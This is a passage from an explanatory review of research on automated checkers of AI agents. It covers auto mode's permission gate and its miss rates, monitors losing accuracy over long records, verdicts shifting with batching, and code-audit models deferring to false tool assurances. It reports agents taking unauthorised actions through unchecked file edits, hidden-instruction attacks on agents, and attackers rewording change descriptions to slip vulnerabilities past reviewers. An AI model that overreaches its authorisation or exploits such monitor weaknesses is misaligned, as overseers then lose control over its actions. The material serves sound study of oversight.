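Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. They wrote 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they could match, and whether they concerned a test system or a live one. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. For instance, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covered only that user's jobs for that ticket, although other jobs had very similar names.

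The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 actions the checker judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits it did not judge | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The last row reflects auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can review them through version control. In this test, however, the project folder contained files that recorded the state of jobs and services, so an edit could make an unauthorised change.

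Exempt edits explain only part of the 81%. Among the actions it did judge, the checker blocked 30% of the unauthorised ones and 32% of the authorised ones (J of about −0.02), so overall its verdicts didn't help distinguish between the two.

Results varied across the tasks in that average. For cancelling jobs, J was 0.36 even with the exempt edits included. More than half of all false rejections came from restarting services, where the agent retried blocked commands one at a time, which added to the count.

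The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus decided whether each action was authorised, and a human agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked. When Ji and colleagues reversed the six disputed labels, the miss rate hardly changed. But if the same share of all the labels were doubtful, about 30 would be in question.

### Why the results differ

Anthropic and Ji et al. agree about how auto mode works, but they tested it on different actions. Anthropic collected its 52 cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which is another case of verification bias. The missing cases are probably subtler, and a checker would probably miss a larger share of them.

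Ji and colleagues, by contrast, filled their test with close calls. These are especially hard for auto mode because its checker doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools. If the agent looks up who owns a job, the checker doesn't get the answer. Anthropic withholds these results to protect the checker from malicious instructions in files and web pages, and accepts that the checker sometimes can't determine where the agent got a job's name.

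Ji and colleagues suspect that the checker reacts to how sweeping a command looks instead of checking whether the user authorised each target. The checker allowed 94.4% of unauthorised actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request was broadest. The mix of tasks also differed between these groups, which explains part of the gap.

They warn that their results are not comparable with the 17% and do not predict how auto mode performs in ordinary use. They also tested only the version available in April 2026. Anthropic later gave the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, after tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In those tests, the miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

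| Test | What the checker should have blocked | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Overreaching actions from real sessions | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests, exempt edits excluded | 70% |
| Apollo Research, after the changes | Artificial attacks | 7% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Auto mode has no single miss rate, so someone deciding whether to use it needs to know which of these actions most resemble the ones their own agent is likely to take.

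### What a company's own test can show

Outsiders can't see a company's real sessions, so they could hardly have made some of these measurements. But the company also chooses the test items, the product version and which results to publish. The 17% figure is more believable because it is unflattering, and Anthropic published it with a warning that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

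Independent test material also helps. Apollo kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. On that set, the improved checker caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. The improvement therefore wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had seen.

Even an independent test may reveal little about how well the checker works. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried to take over agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But with auto mode turned off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checker's help.

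In the August study, auto mode stopped obviously dangerous commands far more often than paid testers did. The testers were working on a project that wasn't theirs, where a mistake would do them little harm, so the study doesn't show whether auto mode would also do better than a developer protecting their own database.

### Very long records

A fifty-prompt session that is long for a person may be short for a language model. In 2026, researchers tested frontier models on much longer records and found that the models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. Reminding the models to look for such actions partly reversed the decline.

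*Paranoid Monitors* describes the opposite problem, excessive suspicion. It tested language models that scored how suspicious an agent's record was, using a task in which the agent made bank transfers. In records longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors scored harmless activity as more suspicious than malicious activity. A two-step method, in which the model first extracts the facts from the record and then judges them, worked much better.

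The two findings are compatible. If length makes checkers worse at telling harmful records from harmless ones, a checker that flags records only on strong evidence will miss more attacks, while one that flags them on weak evidence will raise more false alarms. A test that counts only missed attacks could make the second checker look unaffected.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Their average performance declined smoothly as sessions got longer, but no single model followed that curve. Some declined little, while two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

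Auto mode probably avoided such a decline because it judges one proposed action instead of searching a whole record for a bad one, and because it doesn't read the agent's explanations or tool outputs, which can make up much of a long record. When Anthropic added the explanations and tool outputs to the input, the checker did worse on overreaching actions. Anthropic thinks this is partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. The flat result therefore may not apply to checkers that read everything, or to sessions much longer than those in the study.

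Missing things in a long record is also different from growing tired, because only the model's input has changed, not the model.

### How could a checker know that errors are rare?

When errors become rare, a larger share of a checker's rejections are false alarms, even if the checker behaves as before. At auto mode's error rates from March, 68% of blocked actions would be dangerous if one action in 100 were dangerous, but only 17% if one in 1,000 were. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of judges that look for hidden intentions in language models' answers, plots how this share depends on how common such intentions are. These calculations describe the mix of cases and don't measure whether the checker has become less watchful.

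The rarity of errors can change a checker's behaviour only if the checker has some information about how common errors are. A human operator remembers when the system has worked all morning, but an answer matcher has no such information, and neither does a language-model judge that receives each output in a fresh prompt. The judge's verdicts on the same output may vary randomly, but the chance of each verdict doesn't depend on past cases, even if the last 10,000 outputs were all correct.

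Developers can give a checker such information on purpose or by accident. They may judge many outputs in one conversation, put several in the same prompt, or add notes about past cases. They may also retrain a classifier on recent examples, nearly all of them harmless, or adjust its threshold to reduce false alarms. Auto mode's checker gets some of this information, because its input includes the agent's earlier actions in the same session. It doesn't see its own earlier refusals, because those go back to the agent as tool results, which are left out of the checker's input.

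### Does a run of approvals make the next one likelier?

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether earlier verdicts in a conversation affect later ones. Twelve language models judged whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each item came at the start of a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions, whose answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no" or evenly split.

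On average, the earlier answers shifted the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points. Temkit describes this shift as a pull towards the majority of the earlier answers. The sign of the reported effect contradicts the paper's formula, so the direction given here is based on that description.

If the description is right, a run of acceptable outputs would make a checker a little more likely to accept the next one. But this effect differs from human complacency. Five earlier answers had as much effect as 50, so the models did not become more trusting as the record of success grew. A run of "no" answers also had a stronger effect than a run of "yes" answers, although a checker would see runs of "yes" when errors are rare.

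The shift mattered most for borderline items, and verdicts on clearly bad ones hardly changed. In code review, a long run of good programs would therefore have little effect on whether the model notices a glaring security hole, but might change its verdict on a doubtful design.

The size of the effect is uncertain because about 7% of the responses contained no readable verdict, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the effect would almost disappear. Temkit also did not test a very low error rate, since even the mostly positive conversations contained 10% "no" answers. In any case, starting a new conversation for each item avoids the problem.

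*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) varied the facts and the recorded outcomes of past cases separately and found that they pushed decisions in opposite directions. The paper compares its result for facts to earlier work in which documents received lower relevance scores when they followed highly relevant ones. In a stream of mostly good outputs, a bad one might therefore stand out more, while the run of approvals makes another approval more likely. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether the checker sees the outputs, the verdicts or both.

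### Judging many outputs at once

Developers often have a model judge many outputs in one prompt to save money. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested how much each verdict depends on the other items in the prompt. Five small open-weight models judged the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11–22% of the decisions on two tasks, finding harmful comments and grading short answers. Minor changes to the prompt's wording explained only part of this. In larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6–15% of decisions changed.

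In one example, a model marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. The model was highly confident each time.

These changes are hard to see in a summary score, because some items move up while others move down. Overall, the models were about as good at ranking harmful comments above harmless ones as when they judged each comment alone. To see why individual verdicts can still be unstable, suppose a judge accepts an item in a share p of all possible batches. Two random batches will then give different verdicts with probability

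2p(1 − p)

If the judge accepts the item in 80% of batches, two batches will disagree 32% of the time.

Xie and Alanwar also examined how the other items in a batch affect a verdict. Replacing the model's earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7–23% of its decisions, and replacing the other items' texts changed 9–26%. The effect was small where the right answer was clear, with only 2.9–3.9% of decisions changing when models sorted reviews by star rating. They recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time and storing the processed instructions for reuse, which avoids most of the extra cost of judging items separately.

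Because the batches were random, they all contained roughly the same mix of good and bad items. The study therefore shows that a verdict can depend on the surrounding items, but it does not show that a checker becomes more lenient when few items are bad.

Putting several criteria into one prompt can make a judge more lenient. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), it made the small Qwen2.5-3B accept more outputs, both right and wrong. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed less. This effect comes from the number of judgments in the prompt, so it isn't evidence that judges become more lenient when errors are rare.

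### The nearest test of rarity

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) had three small language models make the same tool call repeatedly, and varied the call's failure rate from 20% to 0.01%. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, about 28 words, at a failure rate of 5%. At the three lowest rates, they averaged 17 to 19 words.

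This measures how much a model writes about a failure, and a shorter explanation doesn't mean the model is more likely to miss one. At the lowest failure rates, random sampling produced no failures, so Mao forced some to occur in separate runs of manageable length. A failure labelled "one in 10,000" may therefore not have followed thousands of successes.

None of these studies cleanly tests whether the rarity of errors makes an automated checker more likely to miss them. A suitable test could place the same wrong output at the same position in two batches of 25, one where it is the only wrong output and one where there are 11 others.

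### Errors outside the instructions

A checker can also miss an error because it was told to focus on something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four language models 64 radiology cases. Each case described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When Shin instead asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

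Shin compares this to experiments in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The comparison helps predict what a report will leave out, but the cause may be different. A language model may have used the information about the second finding and left it out because nobody had asked for it. The omission also depends on the instruction, not on how long the model has worked or how rare the finding is, so it isn't evidence that the model became less watchful.

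But the practical risk is similar. A judge told to check only whether a program meets its specification may not report a security hole. In a smaller test of 24 cases, Shin added a second model with open-ended instructions, and it reported every finding the first had left out.

Broad instructions can also lead to more errors. In *Unknown Unknowns*, the judges first looked for one named kind of hidden intention and then for any kind. Without the name, OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of hidden intentions, up from 22%, and Claude Opus 4 wrongly flagged 66% of harmless answers, up from 15%. A team could run a narrow check for each known danger and a separate open-ended check for the rest, but it would need to measure how many false alarms the open-ended check adds.

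## Do automated checkers defer to earlier approvals and to other tools?

Language-model checkers defer to other tools, most clearly when a tool wrongly reports that code contains a safety check. In the best-controlled study, such reports made several models miss more security holes, while false warnings did little harm. An answer matcher doesn't defer to another tool unless a programmer makes that tool's verdict one of its inputs.

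There is less evidence that a source's good record makes models check too little. In one experiment, several models checked reliable partners less, but checking less was a sensible policy in that game.

### The same code with true and false notes

Liu and Gao studied how language models use notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They took C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real security repairs that contains each function before and after the fix. A model read one function and judged it "vulnerable" or "safe". Calling a vulnerable function safe is a false acceptance, and calling a repaired one vulnerable is a false rejection.

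The researchers built their own analyser so they would know which notes were true. For each risky operation, it lists what the code does and does not guarantee at that point. Suppose a function reads entry n of an array with 256 entries. The read is safe only if earlier tests rule out values of n below 0 and above 255, and the vulnerable version lacks one of those tests. A false assurance is a note to the model that the missing test exists, citing a line that contains something else. A false alarm is a note that the repaired version lacks a test it actually has. A careful reader could refute either note from the code.

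True and false notes both draw attention to an operation. To isolate the effect of a note's truth, Liu and Gao compared false and true notes about the same operations in the same function.

They also needed a measure other than accuracy, because a model that calls nearly everything vulnerable has little room to move when it reads a false alarm. Their measure is how far false notes move verdicts towards the notes' own claim:

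assurance shift = P(safe | false assurances) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarms) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The assurance shift uses only vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift only repaired ones. Suppose a model calls 25 of 100 vulnerable functions safe when given true notes and 36 when given false assurances, a shift of +0.11. It also calls 33 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable when given true notes and 21 when given false alarms, a shift of −0.12. The asymmetry is the first shift minus the second, or 0.23. It would be zero if the model followed both kinds of false note equally.

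### False assurances did more harm than false alarms

The first four model configurations gave these results. The figures for deepseek-v4-pro come from fewer than 30 functions of each kind.

| Model | Vulnerable functions found: true notes | False assurances | Repaired functions cleared: true notes | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
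| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False alarms often improved the model's verdicts. The model checked the flagged operation, found the test that had been reported missing, and cleared the function.

Liu and Gao devised the asymmetry measure after seeing these results, so they tested it on seven new models. False assurances lowered detection of vulnerable functions by 13 to 19 points in four of the seven. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. The mean asymmetry across the new models was +0.16 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six. The exception, kimi-k2.6, called 79% of functions vulnerable when it had true notes, and neither kind of false note affected it.

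The harm in practice depends on how often a tool gives false assurances. If one vulnerable function in 20 came with a false assurance, an 11-point drop on those functions would lower detection across all vulnerable functions by about half a point. But the benefit of true notes was also small. Showing all of them raised accuracy by two points, which could be chance.

### Not checking, or not able to check?

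The models' written answers suggest that they checked false assurances less often than false alarms. According to two language models that labelled a sample of the answers, the DeepSeek models rejected 70–81% of false alarms but only 43–50% of false assurances. They often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on to other operations.

However, false assurances may simply be harder to refute than false alarms, because the model has to establish that the relevant test is missing rather than find one that exists. Liu and Gao therefore gave deepseek-chat the same claims in a separate prompt that asked it only to check each one against the code.

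| Kind of claim | Share the model refuted |
|---|---|
| False assurances | 76% |
| False alarms | 79% |
| True assurances | 2% |
| True warnings | 45% |

The model could refute most false assurances when asked. It refuted false assurances 74 percentage points more often than true ones, so it was not just rejecting everything. For warnings, the gap was only 34 points. The model was therefore better at judging assurances than warnings, yet in the ordinary audit it disputed false assurances less often than false warnings.

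Part of the asymmetry may still arise because false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. Across 57 pairs of functions, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 of the vulnerable versions and every false alarm in 48 of the repaired ones. Functions often came with several false claims, and a single one that the model failed to refute could be enough to mislead it. This test covered only one model.

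The behaviour also varied between sets of functions. On the first set, qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, and its detection hardly changed. On a later set, false assurances lowered its detection by 11 points.

### Other explanations and limits

Liu and Gao suggest that a warning prompts the model to search for the missing test, while an assurance gives it a reason to stop looking, but they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't demonstrate this. Models trained to agree with users may also accept statements that make the task smaller, and a prompt about security may make warnings more prominent.

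The prompt may have encouraged deference by telling the models that the analysis was "exact for this function's code", so a model that relied on the notes was using the information it had. This alone can't explain the asymmetry, because the same description covered the alarms, which the models often disputed. But the study doesn't show how much models would defer to a tool described as fallible.

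Real tools phrase their reports differently and make different mistakes. The models also saw each function on its own, whereas a reviewer could normally look at the code that calls it. All the models came from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu AI or Moonshot AI, and most ran with reasoning turned off. For the seven-model test, the researchers wrote down their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance but published this record only after collecting the data, so no outsider can confirm when it was written.

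### Remedies that worked and remedies that didn't

Liu and Gao tried to make the model more sceptical by rewording each assurance as something "to verify". With this wording, deepseek-chat found 82% of the vulnerable functions that carried false assurances, up from 64%. However, they had chosen the wording because it did best of four on those same functions, and it helped much less on new ones.

| Change to the audit | Model | Functions | Change in detection under false assurances |
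|---|---|---|---|
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | first set | +18 points |
| Assurances reworded as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | new set | +8 points, not significant |
| Claims checked separately, refuted ones shown | deepseek-chat | final test | +12 points |
| Claims checked separately, refuted ones shown | qwen-plus | final test | +6 points, not significant |

In the separate check, the model receives the function and the analyser's claims, quotes the line that decides each claim, and marks the claim confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit prompt then lists the refuted claims as contradicted by the code. In development tests, removing the refuted claims without mentioning them helped about half as much as listing them this way.

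The separate check seems to do more than cancel deference. On the final test, false assurances had lowered deepseek-chat's detection by only six points compared with true notes, but the separate check raised it by 12 points. An auditor that sees a refuted assurance also learns which safety test is missing, which nearly identifies the flaw. With true notes, the separate check did not change deepseek-chat's accuracy. The check doubles the number of calls to the model.

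Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not improve detection, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not improve detection on functions with false ones, and it lowered detection by ten points on functions whose notes were true.

Another approach is to have the model give a verdict before it sees the notes. Asking people to decide before they see an AI system's advice reduces their over-reliance on it. For deepseek-chat, giving a verdict first raised detection under false assurances by about five points in development tests, which could be chance. It was also the only method that made the full set of true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by five points. But the prompt also described the analyser as "sometimes wrong" and told the model to keep its first verdict unless it had confirmed a note that gave it reason to change, so the gains may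 not come from the timing.

### Earlier verdicts and unchecked records

A second checker may see only that an earlier one approved the output. Liu and Gao describe a study by Shahriar and colleagues (2026) in which eight models reviewed code for security after being told that an automated analysis had marked a function safe or vulnerable. The earlier verdict influenced all eight, mainly by changing how readily they called code vulnerable rather than how well they told vulnerable code from safe code. An earlier "safe" verdict would therefore tend to increase false acceptances and reduce false rejections.

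This differs from the asymmetry Liu and Gao found, perhaps because a bare verdict contains no specific claim that the model can check against the code. Hiding the earlier verdict from the second checker keeps it from influencing its verdict, but the second checker may still make the same mistakes independently.

Attackers can sometimes exploit such influence. Liu and Gao cite a study in which attackers repeatedly refined the descriptions attached to proposed code changes and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers. Crude attempts sometimes made the reviewers more suspicious. In another study, misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on frontier models across 100 samples.

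Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether a claim is more persuasive when it arrives as a tool's output. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis. When a tool result contained a wrong code, the model gave that code in 14 of 24 trials. When the same claim appeared in one of the model's own earlier messages, it gave the wrong code in none of 22 usable trials. In a repeat four days later, it gave the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials with the tool result and 0 of 24 with the earlier message.

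The tool format was not essential. In a third experiment, the user told the model to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the code was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. Being told to consult a record may matter more than the record's format.

When the record was marked "unchecked" and other details were added, the model still adopted the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials. It also used correct records less often (3 of 12 trials, down from 11 of 12). In a separate run, the model had a tool for checking the assignment, used it in all 144 trials, and never gave a wrong code.

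Bronder's first three experiments gave the model no independent way to find the right code, so they test whether it relies on an unsupported source, not whether it fails to notice a visible error. They also cover only one model and one artificial task.

### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a suggested answer changes the answer a model was already inclined to give. In their example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the right answer is 127. Across twelve models, wrong suggestions swayed the model more when it already assigned them a high probability. A tool that repeats the model's typical mistakes therefore misleads the model more than one that makes random mistakes at the same rate.

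Their theory can be written in terms of the odds of the right answer against the suggested wrong one:

final odds = (initial odds)ʷ × effect of the suggestion

The exponent w is the weight the model gives to its initial preference. Ideal reasoning would have w = 1, but in the arithmetic tests w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially favours the right answer by nine to one, and the tool's report divides the odds by five. With w = 1, the right answer stays ahead by 1.8 to one. With w = 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 2.4 to one, and the report then puts the wrong answer ahead by about two to one.

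Models gave their initial preference less weight when a tool reported a number than when a user stated it. Liu and Gao note that models often abandon a right answer when challenged, even by an invalid argument. But sycophancy towards users alone can't easily explain the difference, because a tool's report can evidently sway a model even when no user has expressed an opinion.

Models also adopted answers they could recognise as wrong. In logic problems, they adopted 93–100% of the suggestions they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. Judging and answering took place in separate trials, so the models could not see their earlier rejections. Similarly, Liu and Gao found that a model can refute a false assurance when asked and still accept it during an audit. A correct rejection made the most difference where checking took the least effort, so the figures for logic problems may not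 apply to other tasks.

### Does a good record lead to less checking?

One way to look for a parallel to human complacency is to tell a model how accurate a source is and vary that figure.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave each model an answer from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Models switched to the opposing answer more often when the stated accuracy was higher.

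An ideal reasoner choosing between two options should switch to an adviser's answer only if its confidence in its own answer is below the adviser's accuracy. Gemma 3 12B switched at much higher confidence than that when it could not see its first answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner switches | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
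| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice often changed the answer even when it was described as no better than a coin toss. After opposing advice, the model switched in 39% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 85% when it couldn't. Stating a verdict before seeing advice may therefore make a checker more resistant to both bad and good advice. These models are old, and the experiment measured how often answers changed, not how much checking a model does.

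Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured checking directly and varied a partner's actual record. In the study's game, four agents each held one arithmetic puzzle, and the team escaped when one of them submitted all four answers correctly. An agent could spend a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong submission eliminated the agent that made it, but if nobody submitted, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three agents used the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. Chen compared models that remembered earlier games, in which the scripted teammate was always right, with the same models without that memory.

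| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8% |

Checking a reliable teammate less often is the nearest parallel to an operator who looks at a reliable gauge less often. When the scripted teammate failed in the first game, Opus, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made more checks in later games than with a teammate that never failed. Sonnet did not, so its reduction in checks may reflect experience of the game more than the teammate's perfect record. The counts include checks on every teammate, not just the scripted one, and the perfect-record condition had only five runs per model.

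In the games where Chen counted checks, the scripted teammate was always right, so checking its work wasted coins, and the experiment doesn't show that the models checked too little. GPT-5.1 checked least and scored highest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and usually lost because no agent submitted an answer. The counts leave out the games in which the teammate was wrong, so they also don't show whether a good record made later failures easier to miss.

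Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, calculated how much checking is worthwhile in 324 invented scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners. In 74 of them, the model could pay to test a partner before starting, and the test was worth its price in 42 of those 74.

The seven models bought a test in 108 of the 224 decisions where skipping it was best. Of those 108 tests, 61 would have been useless even if free. Claude Sonnet 5 bought a needless test in 29 of 32 scenarios, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The models skipped worthwhile tests less often, though Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of 42 scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at every stage in 97% of all scenarios.

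These results are evidence against a general tendency to check too little. But the prompts stated the rules and costs and listed testing as an option. A checker that reads another tool's report may have to recognize on its own that the report needs checking. In seven scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought every worthwhile test that the prompt offered as an audit. In seven matched scenarios, it could learn about its partners only through how it divided the work, and it always chose the option with the lower immediate cost.

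None of these experiments measured whether a source's record of accuracy makes a checker accept more wrong outputs. A direct test would give a checker the same false report after a run of correct reports and after a mix of correct and incorrect ones, then compare how often it accepted the faulty output.

### How close is this to human complacency?

The closest human parallel is missing a problem because an automated aid gave no warning. When it had no other task, deepseek-chat refuted most false assurances, much as the operators in the 1993 flight simulation caught failures when monitoring was their only task. Instructions do not reliably correct the problem in either people or models.

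The models also differed from people in important ways. The operators became less watchful after about 20 minutes with the automation, but Liu and Gao's models had no history with the analyser, so their deference can't have come from its record. People also act on false warnings, whereas these models tended to check false alarms and clear the code. According to research described in *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), people build trust in an adviser slowly and lose it quickly, but four of Chen's models cut their checking sharply within a few games.

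"Complacency" would also suggest that the checker has become less careful over time. A developer might then expect a fresh copy of the model to do better, but a fresh copy given the same false assurance would be just as likely to accept it. The word also implies that the checker relied on the tool more than it should have, which is debatable when its instructions described the tool's analysis as exact. Liu and Gao's term, "automation bias", fits their result better because it doesn't require a history of reliable performance.
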